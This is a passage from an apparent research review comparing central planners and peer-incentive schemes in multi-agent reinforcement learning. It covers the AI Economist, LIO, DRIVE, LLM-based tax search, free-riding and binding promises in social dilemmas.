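*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that agents do not affect one another. Its agents act on a shared state that changes over time, as when several countries' emissions add to the same pollution. The paper shows that a planner with full information can choose payments that make the social optimum the only equilibrium and that add up to zero across the agents. When the planner does not know the agents' preferences, it estimates them over repeated "seasons" and adds random probing that gradually fades. The average gap between the actual and optimal social cost and the average budget imbalance both go to zero.

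This is closer to a real social dilemma, and it shows that a planner can balance its budget while it is still learning. But the state must follow linear equations that the planner already knows, the agents' costs must be quadratic, and the agents must play the exact equilibrium for each season's payments. They do not learn by trial and error, and they never act against their immediate interest to mislead the planner about their preferences. An agent in Escape Room that has not yet learned what the lever does would violate these assumptions from the first step.

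## The case for a planner that sets taxes for a whole economy

Most of the planners in the previous section reward or penalise particular actions, and some set different rates for different agents. Governments usually set general rules that apply to everyone, such as an income tax, and people decide how to respond. Zheng and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find such a rule with the AI Economist, a tax planner trained in the Gather-Trade-Build economy. They published the work in 2020 and revised it substantially in 2021, with changes that affect how strong the results look.

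### From tax rates to income after tax

The seven income brackets copy those of the United States federal income tax for single filers, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars. They begin at 0, 9.7, 39.475, 84.2, 160.725, 204.1 and 510.3 coins. A marginal rate applies only to the part of an income that lies inside its bracket. If bracket $b$ runs from $m_b$ to $m_{b+1}$ and has the rate $\tau_b$, an agent that earns $z$ in a tax year owes

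$T(z) = \sum_b \tau_b \, \max(0, \, \min(z, m_{b+1}) - m_b)$

With $N$ agents and the revenue shared equally, the income of agent $i$ after tax is

$\tilde z_i = z_i - T(z_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j T(z_j)$

Suppose four agents earn 100, 30, 20 and 10 coins and are taxed at the real federal rates, which are 10, 12, 22 and 24 per cent in the first four brackets and 37 per cent in the top one. The agent with 30 coins pays 10 per cent on its first 9.7 coins and 12 per cent on the other 20.3, or 3.41 coins in all.

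| Income | Tax | Equal share of revenue | Income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.17 | 6.20 | 88.02 |
| 30 | 3.41 | 6.20 | 32.79 |
| 20 | 2.21 | 6.20 | 23.99 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 6.20 | 15.19 |

The three poorer agents get back more than they pay, although everyone faces the same rates.

The planner's main objective multiplies equality by productivity. If agent $i$ holds $x_i$ coins, equality is

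$eq = 1 - \dfrac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{(N-1)\sum_i x_i}$

Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. In the example, the tax raises equality from 0.42 to 0.53. Total income is 160 in both cases, so the objective rises from about 67 to 84. But taxes also discourage work. If total income fell by more than about 21 per cent while equality stayed at 0.53, the economy would score lower than it did without the tax.

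The alternative objective weights each agent's utility by the inverse of its income, so an agent with 10 coins counts ten times as much as an agent with 100.

### Training the taxpayers first

The AI Economist's planner is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent whose actions are tax rates. This dual-RL design failed for Yang and colleagues in Escape Room because of delayed credit, but Zheng and colleagues make it work by training in stages.

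In the first phase there are no taxes, and the agents learn to gather, trade and build. The simulation gradually introduces a penalty for labour during this phase. Most actions require labour and few earn coins, so an untrained agent that faced the full penalty could learn to do nothing.

The planner starts to set taxes in the second phase, under a ceiling on marginal rates that rises from 10 to 100 per cent. An untrained planner picks rates almost at random, and without the ceiling it would sometimes take everything an agent earned, even if the agent had worked sensibly. Early in this phase, the planner also receives a large bonus for unpredictable choices, so the agents practise under a wide range of tax rates before it begins to optimise.

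This practice probably does the most to solve the problem of delayed credit. Agents can see the current tax rates, and once they have learned to respond to many different rates, they can adjust as soon as the rates change. The planner's reward within an episode then reflects the taxes it chose in that episode, so ordinary reinforcement learning can work. However, this requires a long training run, with a second phase of a billion steps in the 2021 version.

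### Comparison with the best formula in economics

Economists already have a method for setting marginal tax rates. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived the standard formula in 2001:

$\tau(z) = \dfrac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + \alpha(z)\, e(z)}$

Here $G(z)$ is the weight the planner gives to people who earn more than $z$, compared with the average person. The term $\alpha(z)$ measures how many people earn about $z$ relative to the number who earn more. The elasticity $e(z)$ is the percentage by which income rises when the fraction of income people keep rises by 1 per cent. Raising the marginal rate at $z$ brings in revenue from everyone above $z$ but discourages people at $z$ from earning more, and the formula balances the two effects.

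The marginal rate depends heavily on the elasticity. If $G = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 2$, the rate is 31 per cent at an elasticity of 0.87 and 12 per cent at an elasticity of 3.

Zheng and colleagues first test the learned planner in a simple economy where the Saez formula should be right. Each of a hundred agents chooses once how many hours to work at a fixed personal wage, and no agent's income depends on what the others do. An agent's utility is its income after tax minus $0.0005\,l^{3.5}$ for $l$ hours. Agents work until the marginal benefit of an hour equals its marginal cost, so their income before tax is proportional to the fraction of each extra coin they keep, raised to the power 0.4. Everyone therefore has an elasticity of 0.4, and a tax that takes half of each extra coin cuts income by about a quarter compared with no tax. The learned tax schedule closely matched the Saez schedule, and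 the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This shows that two-level training can find the right answer in a case where it is known.

Gather-Trade-Build violates the Saez formula's assumption that people respond to taxes independently of one another. With four agents, only the most skilled builder earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket rises, the builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although the higher rate does not apply to them. The standard elasticity does not include this effect. Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from incomes and tax rates in the simulation, but the formula produced the highest welfare with an elasticity of about 3.

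The best-known result comes from the 2020 version of the AI Economist. Over ten runs with four agents, Zheng and colleagues' learned taxes improved the product of equality and productivity by 16 per cent over the Saez formula, the strongest baseline. The learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with no taxes. Part of the improvement came through trade. Under the Saez taxes, the best builder gathered more of its own materials. Under the learned taxes, it bought more from the poorer agents, so it built more and some of its income went to them.

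However, the comparison gave the learned planner an advantage. It optimised the product of equality and productivity directly, while the Saez formula optimised a different, weighted objective and relied on an elasticity estimated by regression. In the 2021 version, Zheng and colleagues tested many elasticities and gave the formula the best one for each objective. They also changed details of the economy, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gains are smaller:

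| Economy in the 2021 version | Gain over Saez, equality × productivity | Gain over Saez, weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents | over 12% | over 8% |
| Ten agents | 8.6% | 2% |

Even 8.6 per cent may overstate the gain over the best alternative, because with ten agents the US federal schedule often beat the Saez formula on equality times productivity. The learned taxes still had the highest average welfare in all six economies that Zheng and colleagues tested. These leads were all statistically significant except one over the federal schedule on equality times productivity. The gains held up even though agents learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

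The learned schedules have no simple explanation. With four agents, the highest rates applied to incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest to the brackets on either side. In economies where a water barrier kept some agents away from the wood, the best schedule depended on which agents were on the richer side. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the method adapts. It also means a schedule learned in one economy may be wrong for another.

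### A test with people

In the 2020 study, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people in the US, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute episodes under no taxes, the US federal schedule, the Saez schedule and a learned schedule, in random order. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

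The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. It did significantly better than all three alternatives on a sum of utilities that gives more weight to poorer players. The planner was not retrained on human behaviour. The only adjustment was to divide the bracket thresholds by three, because people earned less than the simulated agents.

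These results are encouraging but weaker than they sound. The two findings come from separate batches of 51 and 60 episodes, and output varied a lot between episodes, so the experiments could have missed a real difference between the learned and Saez schedules. Zheng and colleagues also dropped 14 of the 125 episodes because total output was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection problems or inactive players. But output was part of what they were measuring, and a tax that discouraged work would also lower it. The game was also simpler than the simulation. Only building required labour, and players couldn't trade because none of the interfaces the team tried was usable enough. Trade had helped the learned taxes beat the Saez formula in simulation.

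### A replication that favoured a different planner

Yang and colleagues compared their MetaGrad planner with the AI Economist's training method in Gather-Trade-Build, on a smaller 15-by-15 map. They reimplemented the AI Economist's method from the published description and ran each method four times. They did not include the Saez formula, so the baseline was the US federal schedule.

MetaGrad reached higher welfare than both when agents learned from scratch, without a tax-free phase or a rising ceiling on rates. It taxed the lowest bracket much more heavily than the federal schedule and the next bracket less, which gave agents more reason to earn enough to leave the lowest bracket. Equality was lower than under the federal schedule, but the less skilled agents had higher incomes because the skilled agents built more and bought more materials from them.

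In another comparison, all methods began with agents that had already learned to work without taxes. MetaGrad again did better than the AI Economist's method, although at first it raised its score for a time by equalising incomes while reducing output. It also beat the federal schedule, except in one run where welfare suddenly collapsed. The AI Economist's method never overtook the federal schedule. It taxed the three lowest brackets at more than 50 per cent, and the least skilled agent stopped gathering altogether. Yang and colleagues think that suddenly introducing a tax planner after a tax-free phase may destabilise learning more than it helps, especially since the settings that control the transition are hard to tune.

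A simpler reason may be that the planner in the replication had far less training experience than the original. The replication's second phase lasted 200,000 episodes of 100 steps each, or about 20 million steps, while the 2021 version of the AI Economist took 27 million steps just to raise the ceiling on tax rates to 100 per cent. The replication's smaller map and shorter episodes may need less training, however. With four runs per method, the result does not show that the AI Economist's planner is worse than a fixed schedule, but it does show that the planner's success depends on training choices that other researchers find hard to reproduce.

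These difficulties are common in reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the algorithms as brittle, inefficient with data and sensitive to their settings, and warns that they can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure. In Rawat's simulations, exact methods generally match or beat reinforcement learning wherever an exact solution is possible. The tax results fit this pattern, since the learned planner matches the Saez formula in the one-step economy and outperforms it where the formula's assumptions fail.

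Rawat also points out that the successes of reinforcement learning rely on accurate simulators. This is a serious limitation for taxation, because a government can't expose its citizens to random tax rates while the planner learns. The planner must learn in a simulation and then move to the real economy, and the only evidence so far that this can work comes from a five-minute game.

### Fixed rates, simple search and language models

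The AI Economist's planner can change its tax rates every year in response to the economy, but this ability may not improve its performance. Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, replaced all of the planner's observations with a constant, so that it could not react to the state of the economy, and found no loss of performance in three runs. Removing the observations from MetaGrad's planner in Escape Room made no difference either.

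If fixed rates are enough, the planner only has to find seven good numbers. Gasztowtt and colleagues therefore tried two simpler ways to search for a good policy. One uses bandit algorithms, which try different sets of rates or incentives, track the average result of each, and increasingly choose the best. The other gives a large language model a description of the game and the earlier proposals with their results, and asks it to propose the next rates. The agents then train under those rates until their behaviour settles, and the result goes into the next prompt. The language model's parameters never change.

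They ran these methods on three social dilemmas. In Harvest, seven agents collect apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and the planner sets a three-tier tax that depends on how many apples an agent has collected in the last ten steps. The other two games are versions of Cleanup and Escape Room, in which the planner sets incentives for kinds of action. The table gives the average group payoff over ten runs and, in brackets, the number of evaluation steps before the method settled.

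| | Harvest | Cleanup | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 (36,000) | 35.6 (90,000) | 25.3 (32) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 (51,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 24.4 (34) |
| AI Economist's method | 44.7 (984,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 23.5 (5,050) |
| Best of three bandits | 47.5 (1,574,000) | 38.2 (2,003,000) | 26.4 (4,301) |
| MetaGrad | 16.5 (did not settle) | 16.4 (did not settle) | 2.5 (did not settle) |

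The language models were far faster but did not achieve better final results. In Cleanup, both fell well short of the AI Economist's method because they tended not to set a large reward for cleaning, an action that earns nothing itself. Gasztowtt and colleagues also found that the models tended to make small changes to earlier proposals when a big change would have been better. Both are small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what newer models could do. The models did significantly worse without the description of the game, so their advantage may come partly from prior knowledge of social dilemmas, and perhaps of these particular games, which researchers had published years earlier.

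The AI Economist's method did well in Cleanup and Escape Room, where a planner of the same kind had failed for Yang and colleagues. This is probably because Gasztowtt and colleagues let the agents finish adapting to each set of incentives before scoring it, so the score reflected the planner's latest choice, without the delay that MetaGrad was designed to handle. MetaGrad's own agents had only one episode to adapt, because following gradients through a long period of training takes too much computation, so its low scores are not a fair measure of it. In Harvest and Cleanup, the researchers also reset the agents to the same pre-trained state before each new proposal, whereas people in a real economy would remember the previous tax rates.

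### Learning how to return the money

The AI Economist learns how much tax to collect and always returns the revenue in equal shares. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) studies a planner that learns how to divide the money.

Each individual in their model sits on a network and belongs to several pools, one centred on itself and one on each of its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to all of their pools, and defectors contribute nothing. Each pool grows up to a limit that rises with the square of the number of cooperators in it, so a pool of five with four cooperators has four times the limit of one with two. The planner then divides each pool among its members, but it cannot create resources or control anyone's choices. Individuals change strategy by comparing their payoffs with those of others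 nearby. Anyone whose resources fall below the minimum contribution cannot cooperate, which Oin and colleagues call a poverty trap.

Two familiar rules for dividing the pools work poorly. Dividing each pool equally gives defectors the same share as cooperators, and both cooperation and resources fall almost to zero. Dividing in proportion to contributions keeps about half the population cooperating but concentrates resources, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of about 0.65. In a 200-step test on networks where a few individuals have many connections, the learned planner achieved almost full cooperation with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

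Oin and colleagues then turned the pattern in the planner's choices into a simpler rule. On networks with uneven connections, the rule protects poorly connected members from the poverty trap, rewards moderately connected ones according to their contributions, and redistributes around the best connected so that resources don't pile up there. The rule came close to the learned planner's results and was more robust to changes in the network and the settings.

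The study strengthens the planner's case, because the game is a real social dilemma and the planner succeeds with transfers alone. It also shows that a learned planner can help discover a rule that people can read and debate before adopting. However, the individuals in the model do not plan ahead, so they never try to exploit the rule.

### What a general rule can and cannot do

All agents in the AI Economist face the same tax rates and know them before they act. The planner does not need to know their skills, and it cannot give one agent special terms. Hua and colleagues' planner, by contrast, gives every agent its own tax rate and allowance. General rules require less trust in the planner, although they offer weaker protection in a small economy. When only one of four agents earns enough to reach a bracket, the rate in that bracket is effectively a personal tax.

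A general income tax can also solve some social dilemmas. With a flat rate $\tau$ and equal shares, income after tax is

$\tilde z_i = (1-\tau) z_i + \frac{\tau}{N} \sum_j z_j$

When a planner taxes all income at a flat rate and shares the revenue equally, each agent ends up with a mixture of its own income and the group average. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, any tax rate above 50 per cent makes cooperation the better choice, whatever the other player does. At 60 per cent, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting. A player facing a defector gets 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

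Redistributive taxes encourage cooperation less as the group grows and when cooperating takes effort that the tax does not count. Suppose an agent can raise the others' total income by 3 coins through work equivalent to 1 coin of effort. If tax revenue is split equally, the agent receives $3\tau/N$ of the increase. With two agents, a rate above two thirds makes the work worthwhile. With four agents, even a rate of 100 per cent returns only 0.75 coins, so no flat tax is enough. A rate that high would also leave agents little reason to earn anything. Zheng and colleagues found that complete redistribution produced almost perfect equality and very low output. A planner that could pay directly for the useful action would need to offer only slightly more than 1 coin.

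An income tax suits Harvest better than Cleanup, because the agents that take the most apples in Harvest also do the most damage, so taxing high incomes discourages the harm directly. Cleaning the river in Cleanup earns nothing, so an income tax cannot target it.

Gather-Trade-Build is not known to be a social dilemma, and its agents can already reward some useful work through trade, since builders pay gatherers for materials. The 16 per cent gain and the smaller gains of the 2021 version are therefore evidence about redistribution, and provide little evidence about whether a tax planner can get agents to cooperate when each would rather not.

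None of these experiments includes a version in which agents can reward or penalise one another, so they cannot show whether a planner does better than peers would. Peer incentives might have helped in the test with people, where players often blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which lowered the group's output. An income tax does not penalise blocking directly. Zheng and colleagues told the players not to communicate and disabled trading, so nobody could pay a player to move out of the way.

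## The case for peers who reward one another

In the arrangements described so far, a single party controls everyone's rewards. With peer incentives, each agent decides how much to reward the others, and does so only when it expects the change in their behaviour to be worth what it gives up. A player trapped in a corner of Gather-Trade-Build, for example, could pay the player blocking it to move.

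### What a group gains by having no centre

Everyone affected by a planner has to trust it. In 2020, Yang and colleagues ruled out training all agents on one group reward, partly because it does not scale easily to large populations and partly because self-interested parties may not adopt it. The second reason also applies to planners. Companies whose agents compete in the same market have little reason to let an outside body change what those agents learn. Peer incentives require less agreement, because an agent can start rewarding others without anyone's permission.

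A planner also needs information that others may hold. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. People know their own circumstances, such as a ship sailing half empty or a machine standing idle, and much of this knowledge is too particular or too short-lived to reach a central office. Prices let people act on what others know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without having to learn why.

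In Cleanup, the agent collecting apples is well placed to judge what a clean river is worth to it, and the reward it gives the cleaner conveys this information. But unlike a market price, which combines the bids of many buyers, a peer's reward reflects only what one giver gains. If four agents collect apples and only one rewards the cleaner, that reward understates the value of cleaning.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) provides evidence that groups can manage shared resources without state control or private ownership. She studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had governed themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason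 to enforce it.

Ostrom's cases support self-government more than payments between individuals. The villagers made rules together and appointed someone to enforce them, which resembles a planner that answers to its subjects. The commons that lasted also had clear limits on who could use them, which fits poorly with another common argument for decentralisation, that agents can join or leave freely.

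Decentralised schemes can also keep working when a participant drops out. Cooperation almost disappeared when Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner in the prisoner's dilemma, but if one of several peers stops rewarding others, only the rewards it gave are lost. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, analyse a scheme in which agents penalise neighbours that gain at their expense. They find that defectors continue to face penalties as long as every agent either follows the scheme or has a neighbour that does.

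Whether agents can join or leave depends on the scheme's design. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, each agent's incentive function is a neural network with one output for every agent in the game, so adding an agent requires a new network. Altmann and colleagues have agents exchange incentives with their current neighbours, which allows membership to change from one step to the next. In one of their games, an agent's neighbours are the agents in view.

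### The planner's rule with a different objective

Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) is the peer scheme of Yang and colleagues. Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function. The incentive function uses the agent's observations and the other agents' actions to give each other agent a reward between zero and a fixed maximum, so it cannot impose fines. The policy learns from the agent's extrinsic reward plus any rewards it receives from others, while the incentive function learns only from the agent's extrinsic return, minus a penalty for giving rewards.

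LIO came before the MetaGrad planner, which Yang and colleagues describe as its centralised analogue. Both repeat the same cycle of play, learning and adjustment. As before, $\hat\theta_j$ stands for agent $j$'s updated policy parameters, and the planner follows

$\sum_j (\nabla_{\theta_p} \hat\theta_j)^\top \, \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J - \nabla_{\theta_p} \psi$

and agent $i$, whose incentive function has parameters $\phi_i$, follows

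$\sum_{j \neq i} (\nabla_{\phi_i} \hat\theta_j)^\top \, \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i - c \, \nabla_{\phi_i} L_i$

The first factor in each sum, the effect of incentives on a recipient's learning, is the same. The other terms differ.

| | Planner | Peer |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets incentives | One planner | Every agent, each with its own function |
| Whose learning it shapes | All agents | All agents except itself |
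| Return it tries to raise | $J$, the group's return | $J_i$, its own extrinsic return |
| Cost it counts | $\psi$, the total of all incentives | $c L_i$, the rewards it gives, multiplied by a weight $c$ |

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, changing $J$ to $J_i$ gives a peer more reason than the planner, before costs, to encourage cooperation. When the other player switches from certain defection to certain cooperation, the peer gains 3 and the other player loses 1. The planner counts both effects, for a net gain of 2, while the peer counts only its own gain of 3.

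Suppose that whatever the giver transfers to the recipient is deducted in full from the giver's own reward. The recipient loses 1 by cooperating and will not cooperate for a smaller transfer, so the giver will offer enough only if its own gain exceeds 1. The two agents therefore make only changes that benefit them jointly, which is the Coasean argument for peer incentives. The argument depends on the full deduction and on nobody else being affected.

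In practice, LIO's givers often faced a much smaller penalty. Yang and colleagues set the weight $c$ to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup, so a giver in Cleanup was penalized 0.0001 for rewarding another agent with 1. In Escape Room the weight was 1, but the penalty had a separate learning rate, a tenth of the rate for the benefits. A giver with almost no penalty has no incentive to consider the recipient's losses. It would use a reward of 1.6 to induce an action that makes the recipient lose 1.5 and earns the giver only 1.

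Yang and colleagues kept the weights low because the cost starts pushing incentives towards zero as soon as training begins, while the benefits appear only after recipients have learned to respond. If the weight is too high, each agent stops giving before it can discover the benefits. Yang and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight during training, and list the problem among their open questions.

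Yang and colleagues also prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2. Each agent gains 2 when the other cooperates, whatever it does itself. It therefore keeps raising its reward for cooperation and lowering its reward for defection until the gap between them exceeds 1 and the recipient starts to cooperate more. The proof uses exact gradients and ignores what an agent loses by giving rewards. The conclusion is plausible even with that loss included, because an agent that gives a reward of just over 1 gains 2 in return.

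### What LIO achieved in Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, LIO came close to the best possible return, which is 9 with two agents and one lever-puller and 8 with three agents and two lever-pullers. Yang and colleagues ran each method 20 times. Agents that treated giving a reward as an ordinary action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs because they faced the same problem of delayed credit as the dual-RL planner. The version of LIO in which agents estimate one another's policies from observed actions also solved both games, but more slowly.

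The agents divided the work without instruction. One or two became lever-pullers, and the remaining agent rewarded them and left through the door. The lever-pullers gave that agent almost nothing, having learned that rewarding it brought them no benefit.

An asymmetric version of the game shows that the agent receiving rewards can end up worse off. Only the LIO agent can leave through the door, and only the other agent, an ordinary learner, can pull the lever. LIO came near the best joint return of 9, but Yang and colleagues report that the lever-puller's average reward, including what the LIO agent gave it, stayed below the zero it would have earned by not moving. The LIO agent had to give large enough rewards early in training for the other agent to learn to pull the lever. After that, the lever-puller explored so little that it often kept pulling even when the rewards were less than it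 lost by doing so.

A planner that maximises the sum of extrinsic returns could take advantage of a slow learner in the same way. But the peer keeps any reward it doesn't give away, so it gains directly from giving too little, and the agent that loses has no authority to appeal to.

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues used two agents on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells. LIO agents collected many more apples than ordinary learners, which cleaned the river and then competed for the apples. The LIO agents also came close to the performance of a single policy that controlled both agents. One LIO agent spent its time cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

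Yang and colleagues checked whether the harvester was rewarding the right behavior by testing its incentive function on three scripted partners. One cleaned waste, one fired the cleaning beam but missed, and one moved around the river without cleaning. At several points in training, the harvester gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for a miss. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. Its real partner had stopped missing by then, so the harvester may have forgotten the difference. A partner that later learned to fake the work could easily collect rewards from such an agent.

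The games were small, and Cleanup had only five runs. In each game, only one agent received the benefit and had to decide whether to give a reward for it, so the games left out a difficulty that matters in larger groups.

### When the rewards change

The size of peer incentive needed to change behaviour depends on the rewards in the environment. If all payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma increase tenfold, the players face the same dilemma, but defecting now gains a player 10 instead of 1, so a payment of 1.1 no longer has any effect. Altmann and colleagues study this problem, which could arise when sensors wear out, prices move, or agents trained in a simulator are deployed in the real world.

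They compare LIO with two other peer schemes. In MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a token has to be worth at least 1 to ensure cooperation, and after a tenfold increase it would have to be worth 10. The scheme that Altmann and colleagues propose, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), has no fixed value. It works in two steps:

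1. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it received, and both agents adjust their rewards by this difference.

Suppose one player repeatedly defects against a cooperator. The defector sends 4, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with −4. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 4, so they swap payoffs. A player facing a cooperator now gets 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and a player facing a defector gets 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, and it remains better if all payoffs are multiplied by 10, because the adjustment is multiplied by 10 too.

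Altmann and colleagues tested the schemes in the prisoner's dilemma, in Coin with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. In Coin, an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 training epochs. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE did best in both versions of Coin and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead.

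They then multiplied the rewards by a factor that rose steadily, decayed towards zero or increased in steps. A fourth pattern both scaled and shifted the rewards in fading waves. DRIVE kept agents cooperating throughout, apart from brief dips in the fourth pattern when rewards were close to zero. LIO kept them cooperating under all four patterns in four-agent Coin, but its performance deteriorated significantly in the other games. MATE sustained cooperation only in Harvest under the steady increase, and in some cases its agents cooperated less than agents without incentives.

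LIO fails even though it learns how large its incentives should be. Altmann and colleagues explain that the sizes it learns are tied to the scale of the rewards, and that it needs time and experience to adjust. LIO also has a maximum incentive, which Yang and colleagues set at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. If payoffs increase tenfold, no incentive within that limit is large enough.

DRIVE's results show that peer schemes need not depend on carefully chosen incentive sizes, but DRIVE assumes more about the agents. The proof that it withstands changing rewards requires every agent's rewards to change in the same way at the same time. Agents must also follow the protocol honestly, because each one adjusts its own reward. In the example above, the defector has to give up 4 voluntarily. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent that withholds its requests gains no stable advantage, because it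 also gives up the benefits of the exchange. This is doubtful in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector that neither sends nor answers requests keeps its 4, which is more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

DRIVE also compares only agents' rewards, not their actions. In Cleanup, which Altmann and colleagues did not test, a harvester would lose as much to an idle agent as to one that cleaned the river, since both earn nothing. The test with scripted partners shows that LIO can in principle tell the two apart, so DRIVE gives up some ability to reward useful work in exchange for its robustness.

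### Waiting for someone else to pay

When several agents benefit from the same work, each would prefer that another agent reward it. In Escape Room with five agents and two lever-pullers, three agents leave through the door and earn 10 each. Each lever-puller needs a reward of slightly more than 1 to pull. If one of the three rewards both lever-pullers, it keeps just under 8 while the other two keep 10. The lever-pullers then have no reason to shirk, but each agent at the door has a reason to leave the rewarding to someone else, which is called second-order free-riding.

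An agent that rewards both lever-pullers alone still gets about 8, whereas it gets nothing if the door stays shut. But all three agents at the door may wait for another to provide the rewards. Suppose each agent independently rewards both lever-pullers with probability $p$. Rewarding them yields about 8. Waiting yields 10 unless neither of the others rewards them, so its expected value is $10(1 - (1-p)^2)$. The two are equal when $(1-p)^2 = 0.2$, so each agent rewards the lever-pullers about 55 per cent of the time. All three wait, and the door stays shut, in about 9 per cent of cases. With ten agents at the door and the same two lever-pullers, it stays shut in about 17 per cent of cases.

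The agents can do better by splitting the reward for the lever-pullers. If each of the three at the door promises 0.35 to each lever-puller, each lever-puller receives 1.05 and each agent at the door nets 9.3. None of the three gains by withdrawing, because the remaining 0.70 would be too little and the door would stay shut. Cleanup lacks Escape Room's sharp threshold once the river is fairly clean. Apples grow only a little more slowly as waste increases, so a harvester that stops rewarding the cleaners loses a little and keeps everything it would have given them.

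The problem gets worse when the lever-pullers' total loss exceeds what any one agent gains. With sixteen agents and eleven lever-pullers, five agents would earn 10 each and the others would lose 11 in total. The group would gain 39, but no agent would give away more than 11 to earn 10. A planner avoids this problem because it compares the total loss with everyone's gain.

The published results for LIO provide little evidence about this objection, because most of the experiments have only one agent who can benefit. Only one agent leaves through the door in the two main versions of Escape Room, and Cleanup has only one harvester. The exception is an Escape Room with five agents and three lever-pullers, where two agents can benefit. Yang and colleagues report that LIO reached the best possible return there too, so the agents overcame second-order free-riding in at least one small case. Learning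 may help by breaking the symmetry, since one agent can happen to start rewarding the lever-pullers early, and the other then has no reason to.

### Promises that make things worse

Free-riding would matter less if agents could make binding promises before acting. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) studied games in which players, before playing, make binding offers to pay one another depending on what everyone does. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even with complete information and costless contracts, the conditions under which the Coase theorem predicts efficiency.

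Promises work in the prisoner's dilemma used so far. The players can promise each other the transfer that a planner could impose there, 1.1 from a lone defector to the lone cooperator. Both then cooperate and neither pays anything. A player that withdrew its promise, and instead defected while paying the other just over 1 to cooperate, would be left with just under 3, which is less than it gets when both cooperate.

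If a lone defector's payoff rises from 4 to 5 and the rest of the game stays the same, mutual cooperation still gives the highest total, 6 against 5. The table shows each player's payoff when only player A can make promises and A promises B a reward of 1.1 for cooperating.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 5 |
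| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

Player A does better by defecting whatever B does. B knows this, so it cooperates and gets 1.1 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. A ends with 3.9, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A can get as close to 4 as it likes by lowering the reward it promises towards 1.

A player's solo payoff, in Jackson and Wilkie's terms, is the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. Their theorem for two players implies that an outcome can be stable only if each player receives at least its solo payoff. Otherwise, a player could do better by promising to hand back whatever it receives, which cancels the other's promise, and adding the promise it would have made alone. In the changed game both solo payoffs are 4, so a stable outcome would have to give the players at least 8 in total, but their payoffs never add up to more than 6. No pair of fixed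 promises is stable, so mutual cooperation cannot be relied on.

With the original payoff of 4, the solo payoffs are 3 each, exactly what mutual cooperation provides. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, the theorem's condition is that greed must not exceed fear. Increasing that payoff from 4 to 5 raises greed from 1 to 2 and leaves fear at 1.

LIO produced this pattern when only one agent could give rewards. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in their prisoner's dilemma, and the LIO agent learned to defect while rewarding the other for cooperating. The joint reward was about −3, halfway between mutual defection (−4) and mutual cooperation (−2). Greed equals fear in that game, so the LIO agent would have gained nothing by doing this if the rewards it gave had been subtracted in full from its own. Yang and colleagues did not subtract them, so the agent came out ahead.

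### Restricting what players can promise

*A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) showed that players can reach efficient outcomes if their promises of payment follow certain rules. In the first stage of Varian's compensation mechanism, the players name payments. In the second, they act, knowing what everyone has named. Varian lists the prisoner's dilemma among the problems the mechanism solves.

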